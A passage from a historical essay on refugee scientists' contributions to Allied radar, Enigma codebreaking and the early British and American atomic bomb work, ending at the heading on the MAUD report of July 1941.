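The group studied how the atmosphere bends and weakens radio waves, and how echoes from the sea clutter a radar screen. Hoyle and Bondi also helped plan trials with a radar set on the summit of Snowdon, in Wales. Gould quotes a colleague who said these trials greatly influenced the development of airborne early warning, in which an aircraft carries radar to see beyond a ship's horizon. Gold's biographers credit him with working out how landing craft could use radar to find the right beaches on D-Day.

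Otto Böhm is less famous than either, but his contribution to naval equipment is easier to identify. He had been research director of Telefunken, a leading German radio company, until Nazi persecution forced him to leave. At Witley he designed aerials for the Navy's new generation of 10-centimetre sets. They were called "cheeses" because of their shape, a thin slice of a curved reflector between two flat plates. Each was wide but not tall, so by the rule above its beam was narrow from side to side and broad from top to bottom. It could therefore give an accurate bearing without losing the target each time the ship rolled. Böhm also knew how to design radio equipment for manufacture, a skill that few of the émigrés from universities had. Ralph Benjamin, a younger refugee from Germany, worked first on detecting periscopes and snorkels, the tubes through which submerged submarines drew in air,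 and later on equipment for telling friendly craft from hostile ones.

These were useful jobs in a large organisation. The Navy's experimental staff numbered nearly 1,000 when the move to Surrey began, and theory was one of twelve technical divisions in the radar department. The Navy had begun fitting 10-centimetre radar to its escort ships in 1941, the year before Bondi joined. When Gould invited Bondi to speak at an anniversary meeting in 1993, Bondi replied that he had been too lowly, and too absorbed in his own work, to know what the establishment as a whole was doing. He may have been modest, but the size of the staff is consistent with his account.

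### Kompfner's travelling-wave tube

Of the émigrés, Rudolf Kompfner came closest to a major invention. He had trained as an architect in Vienna, moved to London in 1934, and taught himself electronics by reading in the Patent Office Library in the evenings. He sent a paper on magnetrons to the journal *Wireless Engineer*, whose editor showed it to the Admiralty, which decided that it should not be published in wartime. The police interned him anyway in June 1940. He was free by the end of the year, but the Admiralty did not find him a job until September 1941 (Pierce, 1983, *Rudolf Kompfner*). It sent him to the physics department in Birmingham where Randall and Boot had invented the magnetron.

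Kompfner's task was to improve the receiver. Engineers had hoped to strengthen faint echoes with a klystron, which sends a beam of electrons across a narrow gap with a rapidly alternating electric field. At centimetre wavelengths the field reverses while an electron is still crossing, which undoes much of the change in the electron's energy. Late in 1942 Kompfner thought of making the signal travel alongside the electrons, so that each electron would stay in the same part of the wave.

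The difficulty was that radio waves travel at the speed of light, while electrons accelerated by a couple of thousand volts reach less than a tenth of that speed. Kompfner solved this by sending the signal along a long helix of wire. The wave follows the wire at nearly the speed of light but advances along the tube much more slowly because it goes round every turn. *The Travelling Wave Valve* (Kompfner, 1946) describes the helix in the first tube as having 5 turns to the centimetre, wound on a rod a quarter of an inch thick. That is about 12 centimetres of wire for each centimetre of tube, so the wave advanced at about a twelfth of the speed of light. Electrons in the beam, accelerated by 1,830 volts, travelled at almost exactly the same speed.

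The electron beam runs down the middle of the helix. The wave's electric field speeds up some electrons and slows others, so they gather into bunches. The bunches induce a wave in the helix that adds to the original one, and the stronger wave bunches the electrons more tightly. The signal therefore grows exponentially along the tube. The extra energy comes from the beam, because the wave slows more electrons than it speeds up. Because the helix is not tuned to any one frequency, the tube can amplify a wide range of frequencies at once, which a klystron can't.

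Kompfner's first working tube multiplied the power of a signal by six. Brittain (1997), in *Rudolf Kompfner and the Traveling-Wave Tube*, dates this to 1 November 1943, while Kompfner wrote that the first test was in December. An amplifier for faint echoes must also add little noise of its own. Engineers measure this by the noise factor, which compares a receiver's noise with that of an ideal one, so lower is better. The first tube had a noise factor of 20 and a later one 12, far better than the klystron's 1,000 or more but roughly the same as the 10 to 100 of the simple crystal detectors that the armed forces were already using.

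The tube was not used during the war. Kompfner explained that there was little demand for it, because a better receiver could improve on a good crystal by a factor of three or four at most, and engineers could get the same gain more easily by raising the power of the magnetron. According to Brittain, he had pursued the idea as a "spare-time amusement" while klystrons remained his official job. The tube stayed secret until June 1946, and its first practical use was to relay BBC television between Manchester and Edinburgh, according to the Science Museum's *First sealed-off travelling wave tube, made by Rudolf Kompfner, England, 1945-1946*. It later became essential to communications satellites.

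Others had thought of the traveling-wave tube before Kompfner. *The Traveling-Wave Tube in the History of Telecommunication* (Minenna, André and colleagues, 2018) credits Andrei Haeff, a Russian-born researcher in California, with the first version in 1933. Nils Lindenblad, at the American company RCA, designed one much like Kompfner's in 1940. RCA owned both inventions but did not develop them. Kompfner seems to have known nothing of them, and his persistence turned the idea into a device that people used. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had been studying how waves act on electron beams at the same time. He admitted that he missed the main effect because he only made calculations, while Kompfner wound a helix and tested it. Kompfner did so after experts had told him that a helix would not carry microwaves.

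### Bethe and Bloch in America

Hans Bethe contributed a theory of how waves pass through holes much smaller than their wavelength. Inside a radar set, hollow metal pipes called waveguides carry microwaves between the magnetron and the aerial. Engineers often need to draw off a small, known fraction of the power, for instance to measure it, and a simple way is to make such a hole in the wall between the waveguide and a second one beside it. Until then, the usual theory worked only for openings larger than the wavelength.

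Bethe showed that a small hole acts like two tiny aerials, one electric and one magnetic. The power that gets through increases with the sixth power of the hole's radius, so doubling the radius lets through 64 times as much. When the hole connects two waveguides, the waves from these aerials reinforce each other in one direction along the second guide and largely cancel in the other. An engineer can therefore measure the power going out to the aerial separately from the power reflected back, and a large reflection indicates a fault. The *Physical Review* received Bethe's paper in January 1942 but did not publish it until 1944. Engineers still use the result, and RF Essentials' *Bethe-Hole Coupler* calls it one of the foundations of their field. During the war, engineers could probably have found workable hole sizes by trial and error, though more slowly. Bethe worked at the Radiation Laboratory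 for part of 1942 and then left for Los Alamos.

Felix Bloch, a Swiss physicist of Jewish descent, left his post at Leipzig in 1933 and went to Stanford. After a short time on the bomb project, he moved to the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, where he worked on radar countermeasures for the rest of the war. These included transmitters that drowned out the echoes enemy radar relied on and strips of foil that produced false ones. The team was large, and Bloch's own contribution is hard to separate from the rest. The electronics he learned there helped him after the war to detect the magnetism of atomic nuclei with radio waves, for which he shared the Nobel Prize in 1952. Another émigré, Arthur von Hippel, who had first gone to Turkey, studied insulating materials for radar at MIT.

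### Whether radar needed the émigrés

Radar would almost certainly have succeeded without the émigrés. By 1939 ten countries had working sets, among them Hungary, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Goss and colleagues argue that radar emerged almost inevitably once engineers had good cathode-ray tubes and valves. They cite Brown's view that amateurs would have built thousands of sets if the parts had been cheaper. When British and American officials compared their long-wave equipment in September 1940, they found it almost identical, although neither country had known about the other's work. The magnetron was a more unusual achievement, but British physicists had built it before any of the émigrés discussed here joined the work.

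The émigrés may still have mattered more than this suggests. Each side kept countering the other's latest device, so a better aerial or a way to detect snorkels could save ships if it arrived a few months earlier. Good theorists were scarce, and two of the four people at the core of Hoyle's group were refugees. Restrictions on enemy aliens also kept émigrés out of radar work while the main inventions were being made, so their record partly reflects when their hosts let them in. Kompfner knew enough about magnetrons in 1940 to write a paper that the Admiralty wanted to keep secret, but more than a year passed before it gave him a laboratory.

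If Böhm, Bondi and Gold had never reached Britain, the Navy would probably have had some of its radar equipment later, or in a less effective form. That would have hurt the Allies in the war at sea, but much less than if Britain had not had the magnetron or the United States had not paid to develop it.

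## Codebreaking: knowledge handed over, exiles kept out

Scientists who fled Germany had even less to do with breaking Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine, than with radar. The decisive help from abroad came from Marian Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki, three mathematicians who worked for the Polish government and became exiles only when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Five weeks earlier, Poland had told Britain and France what it knew about the machine. When two of the mathematicians finally reached Britain in 1943, the British kept them out of Bletchley Park, the country estate where British codebreakers had built on their discoveries.

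### How Rejewski broke Enigma

In early 1929 the Polish Cipher Bureau ran a codebreaking course for mathematicians at the University of Poznań. It chose Poznań largely because the city had belonged to Germany until the end of the First World War and the students spoke good German, according to Foucrier's *Enigma, les décrypteurs polonais et les services secrets français, 1932–1945* (2019). Rejewski then spent about a year at Göttingen before the bureau hired him and his two colleagues in 1932.

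An Enigma machine looks like a typewriter. Pressing a key sends a current through a plugboard, which swaps some pairs of letters, and then through three wired rotors to a reflector. The reflector sends the current back by another path to light a lamp under the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor moves one step with each keystroke, so the substitution keeps changing. Because of the reflector, if the machine turns A into K at a given position, it also turns K into A, so a recipient can decipher a message by typing it on a machine with the same settings.

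German headquarters issued daily settings: the order of the rotors, the position of a ring on each rotor, the plugboard connections and a common starting position. For each message the operator also chose three letters, the message key, which set the position of the rotors at the start of the text. To share the key with the recipient, he typed it twice from the common starting position and sent the resulting six letters at the head of the message. The repetition guarded against transmission errors, but it also left a pattern, because the first and fourth letters encrypted the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

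In an example from Welchman's *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* (1986), a message begins DMQ VBN. D and V both stand for the first letter of the message key, enciphered at the first and fourth positions. Rejewski did not know that letter, but because each substitution works both ways, D in first position always stood for the same letter, and that letter always became V in fourth position. Every message that day beginning with D therefore had V in fourth place. A message beginning VON PUY linked V to P, and one beginning PUC FMG linked P to F. After ten letters the chain returned to D. About 60 messages were enough to sort the whole alphabet into such chains, and Rejewski could do the same with the second and fifth letters and with the third and sixth.

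He guessed that some operators had lazily chosen message keys such as AAA, and used this to work out what the machine did at each of the six positions. He still had to find the wiring of the rotors, though he had never seen a military Enigma. He had reduced this to a set of equations when, on 9 December 1932, his superiors gave him German operating instructions and the daily settings for September and October. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher office, had sold them to French intelligence, which passed them to Warsaw.

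The rotor order differed between the two months, which let Rejewski work out the wiring of two rotors, and the third was then fairly easy. His last obstacle was the order in which the machine connected its keys to the rotors. The commercial model followed the keyboard layout, but Rejewski guessed correctly that the military model used alphabetical order. In January 1933, the month Hitler became chancellor, the Poles began to read current German messages. Historians disagree about whether Rejewski could have succeeded without Schmidt's documents, but most think the documents were decisive.

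The chains later gave the Poles a much faster way to find each day's settings. The plugboard could swap six pairs of letters in about 100 billion ways, but this changed only the letters in the chains, not the chains' lengths. The lengths depended on the order and position of the rotors, which had only 6 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 105,456 possible combinations. The team built a machine to help them catalogue the chain lengths for every combination on cards. Once the catalogue was complete, they could usually find the day's settings in 10 to 20 minutes. Rejewski's *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* later explained the mathematics behind these methods.

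### From 6 rotor orders to 60

On 15 September 1938 the Germans stopped using a common starting position. Each operator now chose his own and gave it at the start of the message, so a day's messages no longer formed chains. But operators still enciphered the message key twice, and within a few weeks the Poles had two new methods.

Both relied on messages in which the same letter appeared twice, three places apart, such as a first and a fourth letter that were both S. Only about 40 per cent of rotor positions could produce such a repeat, so each repeat ruled out about 60 per cent of the possibilities. The operator's announced position did not reveal the rotors' actual position, which also depended on the secret ring settings. There were 17,576 possible ring settings (26 × 26 × 26), and for any one rotor order, ten repeats would reduce these to about two (17,576 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 1.8).

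Zygalski found a way to do the elimination with perforated paper. Each rotor order needed a series of 26 sheets, one for each position of the left-hand rotor. A sheet carried a grid of the positions of the other two rotors, with holes wherever a repeat was possible. The team stacked the sheets for the day's repeats, shifting each to match the position the operator had announced. Light came through the whole stack only where a ring setting could explain every repeat. The Poles cut about a thousand holes in each sheet with razor blades. Rejewski's method used a machine, the bomba, which automatically turned sets of rotors through every position to find one that could produce three repeats at once. The Poles built six, one for each rotor order.

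On 15 December 1938 the Germans added two rotors to Enigma's original three. Operators still used three at a time but now chose them from five, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles soon worked out the wiring of the new rotors because the SD, the Nazi party's intelligence service, had started to use them while keeping the old common starting position. Poland still knew how to break Enigma, but it now needed ten times as much equipment.

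At that point the Poles had six bomby (the plural of bomba) and only two of the original six series of sheets. They now needed 54 more bomby and 58 more series, which meant 1,508 sheets and about 1.5 million holes. The first two series had taken them roughly two and a half months, so at the same pace the rest would have taken about six years. Meanwhile they could read ordinary military messages only when the Germans used one of the two rotor orders they had covered, about one day in thirty on average. Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician who joined Bletchley Park in 1939, considered both tasks practically beyond Poland's resources.

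Money alone would not have solved the whole problem. The bomba worked only if the plugboard left one particular letter unchanged, and from 1 January 1939 the Germans connected between seven and ten pairs of letters on the plugboard instead of between five and eight. With ten pairs connected, only 6 of the 26 letters remained unchanged, so even 60 bomby would have failed on most days. The sheets did not depend on the plugboard, and their main difficulty was the number of rotor orders.

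### The handover and what Britain built

The Poles had told their allies nothing about their success against Enigma for six years. Foucrier attributes this partly to Poland's attempt to maintain relations with both Germany and the Soviet Union, and partly to its knowledge that the Germans were reading French codes. The Poles still revealed little when they met British and French specialists in Paris in January 1939. On 26 July, at Pyry in the woods south of Warsaw, they revealed that they had been reading Enigma messages since 1933, as the History of Government blog's *What's the context?* (2019) recounts. They explained their methods and promised each ally a copy of the machine.

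Dilly Knox, Britain's leading expert on Enigma, was furious at first and insisted that the Poles had merely bought the secret from a spy. He changed his mind the next day, when he met the three mathematicians. His first question was how the machine connected its keys to the rotors. British codebreakers had never found the answer. Tony Comer, a former historian of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, writes in RUSI's *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations* that one of them had suggested the correct order, but that the others laughed at the idea and did not test it. He sees no reason to suppose that the British would ever have succeeded without Polish help.

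Welchman partly agreed. He thought that British work on Enigma might never have got started without the wiring, but also that Knox might have come up with many of the Polish methods himself. Welchman arrived with no codebreaking experience and reinvented Zygalski's sheets within weeks, unaware that colleagues were already making them. Britain might eventually have captured the wiring, as it later captured material that helped it read naval Enigma, but it would have lost valuable time at the start of the war.

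By December 1939, within five months of the meeting at Pyry, Britain had produced the full set of sheets that Poland could not. A set also went to the Polish team, by then working in France. The Poles used theirs to read Enigma again on 17 January 1940, and Bletchley Park followed on 22 January. Welchman had meanwhile seen that reading hundreds of messages a day would require a large organisation. He persuaded his superiors to create one that combined radio interception, the search for daily settings, decoding, and analysis of the messages' contents. The section that found the settings became known as Hut 6.

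In May 1940, soon after the attack on France began, the Germans stopped enciphering the message key twice, which made the sheets useless after less than four months. Hut 6 kept breaking Enigma by exploiting careless operators, some of whom chose message keys that were easy to guess. In the longer term Britain relied on a new machine, the bombe, which Alan Turing designed and Welchman improved. It worked from a guess at part of a message's text, such as a standard greeting. For each rotor position, it tested whether the guess led to contradictory plugboard connections, and stopped where it found no contradiction.

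The head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service committed £100,000 to the bombe, which Comer equates to about £25.5 million today. Hut 6 had between eight and twelve of the machines by August 1941, and Britain eventually built more than 200. Comer considers the bombe an original design inspired by the bomba, while Welchman wrote that the two shared only the idea of driving rotors automatically through every position. Either way, Polish methods gave Bletchley Park only a few months of decrypts. Their greater importance was that these early successes persuaded the government to pay for the work that followed.

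### Rejewski and Zygalski in exile

The Polish codebreakers crossed into Romania on the night of 17 September 1939. Officials at the British embassy in Bucharest told them they would have to wait for instructions from London. The French embassy gave them visas and tickets to Paris at once, and by October they were working under French intelligence at a château outside the city.

France had been the first to obtain Schmidt's documents, but its military codebreakers had quickly decided that Enigma was unbreakable. Foucrier (2023) explains in *Why the French military cryptanalysis failed to break Enigma* that France could read it only because of the exiles, and only from January to June 1940. The exiles deciphered 3,842 messages and warned of the coming German attack, but the French general staff did not act on the warning. Dermot Turing (2018), in *The Poles and Enigma after 1940*, finds that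 their work had little effect on military operations. France lacked the means to make much use of the exiles' expertise, whereas Britain had the means but only the knowledge they had handed over.

Dermot Turing, Alan Turing's nephew, also points out that Bletchley Park tried to recruit the Poles in January 1940 and again that June, after France had fallen, contrary to the common belief that it rejected them from the beginning. But the French evacuated them to North Africa. Rejewski and Różycki wanted to go on to Britain, but their Polish commander, Gwido Langer, overruled them, and that autumn they returned to a château in southern France. There they worked in secret for the Allies while the collaborationist Vichy government paid their wages. They had to chop wood and peel potatoes, and the nearest bath was 27 kilometres away.

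For most of that time they had at most one working copy of the Enigma machine, so they worked mainly on ciphers they could break by hand. Their reports on SS massacres in Belarus and Ukraine were highly prized in London. Różycki drowned in a shipwreck in January 1942. When German troops occupied southern France that November, the others fled. The Germans captured Langer and his deputy, while Rejewski and Zygalski crossed the Pyrenees, spent several months in Spanish prisons, and reached Britain on 3 August 1943.

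The Poles placed them in their army's signals intelligence unit at Felden, north-west of London, where they worked on German police and SS radio traffic. They probably never worked on Enigma again, but one of their targets, known as TGD, was an Enigma cipher that Hut 6 never broke. Dermot Turing credits them with particular success against German police signals and infers that Britain must have lent them a machine, though he found no record of one. The letter of thanks he quotes mentions TGD traffic "taken at Felden", which may mean that the unit only intercepted it.

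In July 1944 Britain told the Polish staff that it no longer needed the police messages, and Rejewski had little to do for several months. On 20 October he wrote a long memorandum that set out what Britain's work on Enigma owed to the Poles and asked to take part in that work. Polish intelligence supported the request and passed it on, but nothing came of it. Dermot Turing found no sign in Bletchley Park's files that the memorandum ever arrived. In November Rejewski's superiors moved him to Soviet ciphers.

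Historians give several reasons why Britain excluded the two men. Foucrier stresses that they came under suspicion because they had spent two years in Vichy France. Dermot Turing adds that they were under Polish rather than British command, and that by 1944 the British considered Poland an unreliable ally because it was increasingly at odds with the Soviet Union. Rejewski meant to go home after the war, and he would have taken anything he learned at Bletchley Park to a country under Soviet influence.

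The Polish codebreakers also had nobody to speak for them. Knox had died in February 1943, and Alastair Denniston, who had led the British party at Pyry, had moved to other work. Knox had been so secretive that Welchman, who organised Hut 6, did not realise until 1981 how much he owed to Rejewski.

By 1943 the exclusion of Rejewski and Zygalski probably did the Allies little harm. Bletchley Park was finding thousands of Enigma settings a month with its bombes, and its best mathematicians had moved on to other problems. The two men would have been more useful in 1940, when Britain wanted them but could not get them. Britain managed without them because the Poles could pass on much of what they knew through a copy of the machine, a set of wiring diagrams and a method they could explain in two days.

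### What German speakers contributed

Several people born in Germany worked at Bletchley Park, but the best-known of them had not fled the Nazis. According to Sugarman (2005), in *Breaking the codes*, Walter and Ernest Ettinghausen were born in Munich, where their father was working, and the family returned to England in 1920. Walter led a team that translated deciphered German naval messages, and Ernest worked alongside him. A director of GCHQ wrote in The Jewish Chronicle that Walter was surprised to receive clearance, given his birthplace. Walter supposed the recruiters had realised that he and his brother, as Jews, had an extra reason to fight Hitler.

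Rolf Noskwith's family left Chemnitz for Nottingham in 1932, the year before Hitler took power. While he was studying mathematics at Cambridge, recruiters turned him down because of his German birth, but he succeeded at a later interview and arrived at Bletchley Park in June 1941. He worked on naval Enigma, guessing the text of messages for the bombes to test, and he broke a special cipher that the German navy reserved for officers. The National Archives holds a Bletchley Park file from 1940 to 1944 titled *Aliens working at Bletchley Park and aliens staying with staff*. The title suggests that Bletchley Park also employed some foreigners, but does not show how many were refugees.

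Other branches of intelligence needed refugees because they spoke German. At the Royal Air Force's listening stations on the coast, operators wrote down what German pilots said to each other and to their controllers. When the RAF ran out of suitable British linguists, it recruited other German speakers and eventually German refugees. Arthur Bonsall, who worked in Bletchley Park's air section, recalls in *Bletchley Park and the RAF Y Service* that the refugees were loyal and very good at the work. But because of their presence, the authorities limited the secret information sent to the main station, at Kingsdown in Kent. During the Battle of Britain, the stations reported when German fighters took off and how high they were flying, and could distinguish fighters from bombers better than radar could. Bonsall does not say whether the refugees had joined by then.

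Refugees also eavesdropped on prisoners of war. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the rooms of captured Germans at three country houses, but by the middle of the war the conversations had become highly technical and British-born listeners struggled with the dialects. The Secret Listeners, a website about the operation, reports that from 1943 about 103 refugees transferred to the houses from the Pioneer Corps, the army's labour corps. Most were Jews from Germany and Austria. Eric Mark, who had left Magdeburg in 1935, heard captured generals discuss the V-2 rocket. Fritz Lustig left Berlin after the pogrom of November 1938, and the British interned him in 1940. He was later a cellist in an army orchestra, where an acquaintance asked if he wanted more interesting work.

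These jobs required fluent German rather than scientific training. The refugees' German was very hard to replace because few people brought up in Britain could follow a quick conversation between Germans about rockets, whereas British mathematicians could rediscover a Polish method.

### Germany's own mathematicians

The expulsions of 1933 do not explain why Germany failed to protect Enigma. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) shows that the country still had plenty of capable mathematicians, but it was slow to use them. In 1936 the armed forces' cipher office employed no professional mathematicians. The following year it hired Erich Hüttenhain, who had a doctorate in astronomy, and he recruited others, including Ernst Witt, who had studied at Göttingen under Emmy Noether, one of the mathematicians the university lost in 1933. Another recruit, Wolfgang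 Franz, broke a US State Department cipher. By June 1940, according to Comer's RUSI article, the Germans could read every British military cipher system except the Typex machine.

German experts noticed some of Enigma's weaknesses but badly underestimated the danger. Weierud and Zabell attribute this to how Germany used its mathematicians rather than to a shortage of them. Six agencies dealt with ciphers when the war began, and most barely cooperated, which probably made it harder to judge how secure the whole system was.

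## From fission to the decision to build a bomb

Émigrés mattered far more to the atomic bomb than to radar or codebreaking, and they had their greatest influence before any project existed for them to join. Between early 1939 and the summer of 1941, refugee physicists explained how uranium could release its energy, warned the American government about it, and convinced the British that a bomb might be small enough to build. Each time, they needed someone with better access to pass the message on, and their success depended a good deal on who that person was.

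### Fission and Szilard's campaign for secrecy

German chemists discovered fission. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and found barium among the products. A barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom, and no known reaction could have produced it from uranium. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with him for thirty years, to ask for an explanation. Meitner came from a Jewish family in Vienna, and her Austrian nationality had let her keep her research post in Berlin until Germany annexed Austria. She had escaped to Sweden in July 1938.

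Lise Meitner's nephew Otto Frisch, who had lost his post in Hamburg in 1933 and now worked in Copenhagen, visited her at Christmas 1938. They pictured the uranium nucleus as a drop of liquid that an extra neutron could set wobbling until it broke in two. The fragments together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and by Einstein's formula E = mc² the missing mass becomes about 200 million electronvolts of energy. A molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts. Frisch confirmed the split in his laboratory in January 1939 and named it fission, after the division of living cells. Physicists in France and America observed it within weeks, and they would probably have found the explanation almost as quickly on their own.

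Szilard had been expecting a discovery like fission since 1933, when he thought of the chain reaction. If a neutron split a nucleus and the split released two or more new neutrons, each of these could split another nucleus, and the energy released would multiply. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By 1939 he was in New York, where he and Fermi were trying to find out whether fission released spare neutrons. Before they had the answer, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, and asked him not to publish any such result.

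Most physicists disliked the idea of withholding results, because they earned their reputations by publishing first. Fermi reluctantly held back the New York results. The French refused, and in April 1939 they reported that each fission released several neutrons, which left the Americans little reason to stay silent. That June, Hahn's assistant Siegfried Flügge published an article in a German journal on the practical uses of nuclear energy. Flügge also discussed its explosive potential, according to *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022), a history of Britain's part in the bomb. When the war began, physicists in every major country had the same basic facts.

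The campaign had more success in 1940. At Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists relied on a less accurate measurement of their own, rejected graphite, and came to depend on heavy water, a rare form of water that they had to get from Norway. American journals also began to hold back papers on uranium that year, but too late to stop an important one in June. James Chadwick, the British discoverer of the neutron, had his government protest its publication.

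### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and Wigner feared that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, then one of the main sources. They went to see Einstein, who knew the Belgian royal family, at his holiday house on Long Island. Their plan to warn the Belgians grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed on 2 August. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, delivered it on 11 October, nearly six weeks after Germany invaded Poland.

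Einstein warned the president that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though he thought it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia.

Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's standards laboratory. It first provided $6,000 for materials, less than the Rockefeller Foundation had typically spent on two refugee scholars. Lee regards the committee as the start of the American nuclear weapons programme, but also as a disappointment, because Roosevelt did not press for quick results.

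Nearly two years after the letter, which is often said to have launched the Manhattan Project, the United States still had no plan to build a bomb. In 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the work. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* gave the researchers a better than even chance of starting a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, perhaps within 18 months. The reaction would be useful mainly as a source of power.

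American neutrality partly explains the slow response, but the émigrés had also given Roosevelt little reason to hurry. An official who believed all of Einstein's letter could still conclude that the bomb would be enormous and clumsy, and that nobody was likely to finish one during the war.

### What Frisch and Peierls worked out

Frisch was visiting the University of Birmingham when the war began, and he stayed. Its physics department, led by the Australian Mark Oliphant, was busy with the radar work that produced the magnetron. As enemy aliens, Frisch and Peierls, a professor there, could not take part, but they were free to study uranium because officials thought nuclear physics less sensitive, as *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) explains.

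Most physicists who had considered a uranium bomb thought it would take tonnes of material. Francis Perrin in Paris had estimated about 40 tonnes. Peierls had improved on Perrin's method in a paper of his own, but he also expected the answer to be in tonnes. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), a popular account, he was still carrying the unsent manuscript in February 1940. But the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* dates its publication to the autumn of 1939, and adds that he put no numbers into his formulae. German physicists could therefore have read it months before he and Frisch used it.

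These estimates were for ordinary uranium, which is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is the lighter uranium-235, which the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had identified as the part that splits easily. Bohr thought that no country could separate enough of it for a bomb without turning itself into a factory. Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large amount of pure uranium-235. They put rough numbers into Peierls's formula and found that about a pound would be enough to explode.

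No country at war could have separated tonnes of uranium-235. But a plant that produced a few pounds might cost no more than other large weapons programmes, although nobody had yet built such a plant. After the Birmingham calculation, governments that had been asking their scientists whether a bomb was possible could ask how much it would cost and how long it would take.

The estimate of a pound was much too low. Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235, and Chadwick soon noticed that their assumption did not match an American measurement. Later work raised the amount to several kilograms, and then further. But even if the first estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, the amount would still be measured in kilograms. Needing more uranium-235 meant a bigger plant and a longer wait for enough material, but a rich country could still build one.

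They may even have been lucky to underestimate the amount, since a pound of uranium sounded manageable. They also supposed that separating enough material would take only several months in the best case. Both mistakes made the project look easier than it was when they needed busy officials to take it seriously.

### Deterrence, civilians and the fear of a German bomb

In March 1940 the two men set out their findings in a six-page paper that historians now call the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940). Half of it is technical, and the other half, written for readers without a background in physics, is mostly about policy. Peierls typed the paper himself because they did not want to trust a secretary with it.

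Frisch and Peierls argued that no structure could withstand such a bomb and no shelter would protect many people from it. If Germany had one, the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They therefore argued that Britain should start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon, because it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have one. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* credits them with the first statement of mutual deterrence.

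Frisch and Peierls also warned that wind would spread radioactive material and that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". Lee writes that they essentially ruled out ever using it. That is stronger than what they wrote, but they plainly saw the bomb as something to hold in reserve.

Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb project, but they feared one because all the necessary theory had been published and Germany had excellent physicists, several of whom Peierls knew personally. They suggested that British intelligence watch for German purchases of uranium and find out what Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented a way to separate isotopes, was doing. They asked for secrecy because a rumour linking isotope separation with a bomb might give a German scientist the same idea. Szilard had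 tried to persuade scientists in several countries to withhold results for the same reason, but Frisch and Peierls only had to keep their own work secret.

### The MAUD Committee and Simon's factory

Oliphant sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on air defence, and told officials to take it seriously. In 1939 Tizard had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. In February 1940 G. P. Thomson, who had experimented with ordinary uranium for the government at Imperial College, had decided that it was not worth pursuing. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* (2025), the existing committee on atomic energy was about to disband when the memorandum arrived.

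Thomson chaired a new group, which first met on 10 April 1940 and became known as the MAUD Committee. The name came from a misunderstood telegram from Scandinavia that mentioned Maud Ray, a former governess to Bohr's children. Chadwick and Oliphant were original members, and Patrick Blackett joined later.

Tizard still told the War Cabinet that anything of real military significance was very unlikely. But the committee had another reason to continue, because Jacques Allier, a French intelligence officer, told its members that Germany was trying to obtain heavy water. This warning did not come from émigrés and might have sustained some British interest in uranium even without the memorandum, but it included no reason to think that a bomb was practicable.

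At first the MAUD Committee excluded Frisch and Peierls. According to the University of Birmingham, the authorities would not even let them see their own memorandum again. In September 1940 the two men joined a technical subcommittee. *The atomic bomb* (2026) describes the committee as including several émigré and French scientists, which was true only from about that time. Four universities did most of the research, and they hired many refugees because most British physicists were already doing other war work.

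The work was cheap. Until September 1940 the four universities paid for it themselves, and the government's first contracts with them came to £7,500, about $30,000. The Radiation Laboratory's first radar contract, a month later, was fifteen times as large. At Liverpool, Frisch and Chadwick tried to measure how readily uranium-235 splits, while Peierls and Fuchs worked on the theory in Birmingham. They and the British physicist G. I. Taylor also refuted an American paper which argued that a nuclear explosion would do little damage because it would waste most of its energy heating the air.

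The most important question was whether industry could separate enough uranium-235. Franz Simon, who now called himself Francis, worked on this at Oxford with a team of mostly fellow refugees. He had trained as a physicist in Berlin and specialised in very low temperatures, so he was used to difficult work with gases. He joined only after Peierls vouched for him.

In December 1940 Simon described a complete factory that would cover 40 acres, use 60,000 kilowatts of electricity, and employ 1,200 people. He expected it to take 12 to 18 months and about £4 million to build, and to cost another £1.5 million a year to run. He wrote that the scheme was, for its purpose, "not unduly expensive of time, money and effort".

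Simon's estimate was based on small laboratory experiments and proved far too optimistic. The Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* says that by the end of 1940 separation "had been shown to be industrially feasible", but no one had separated uranium in this way on any useful scale. Simon had shown that experienced people could find no obvious reason why it should fail. He had also given ministers a date and a sum they could compare with spending on aircraft.

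### The report of July 1941

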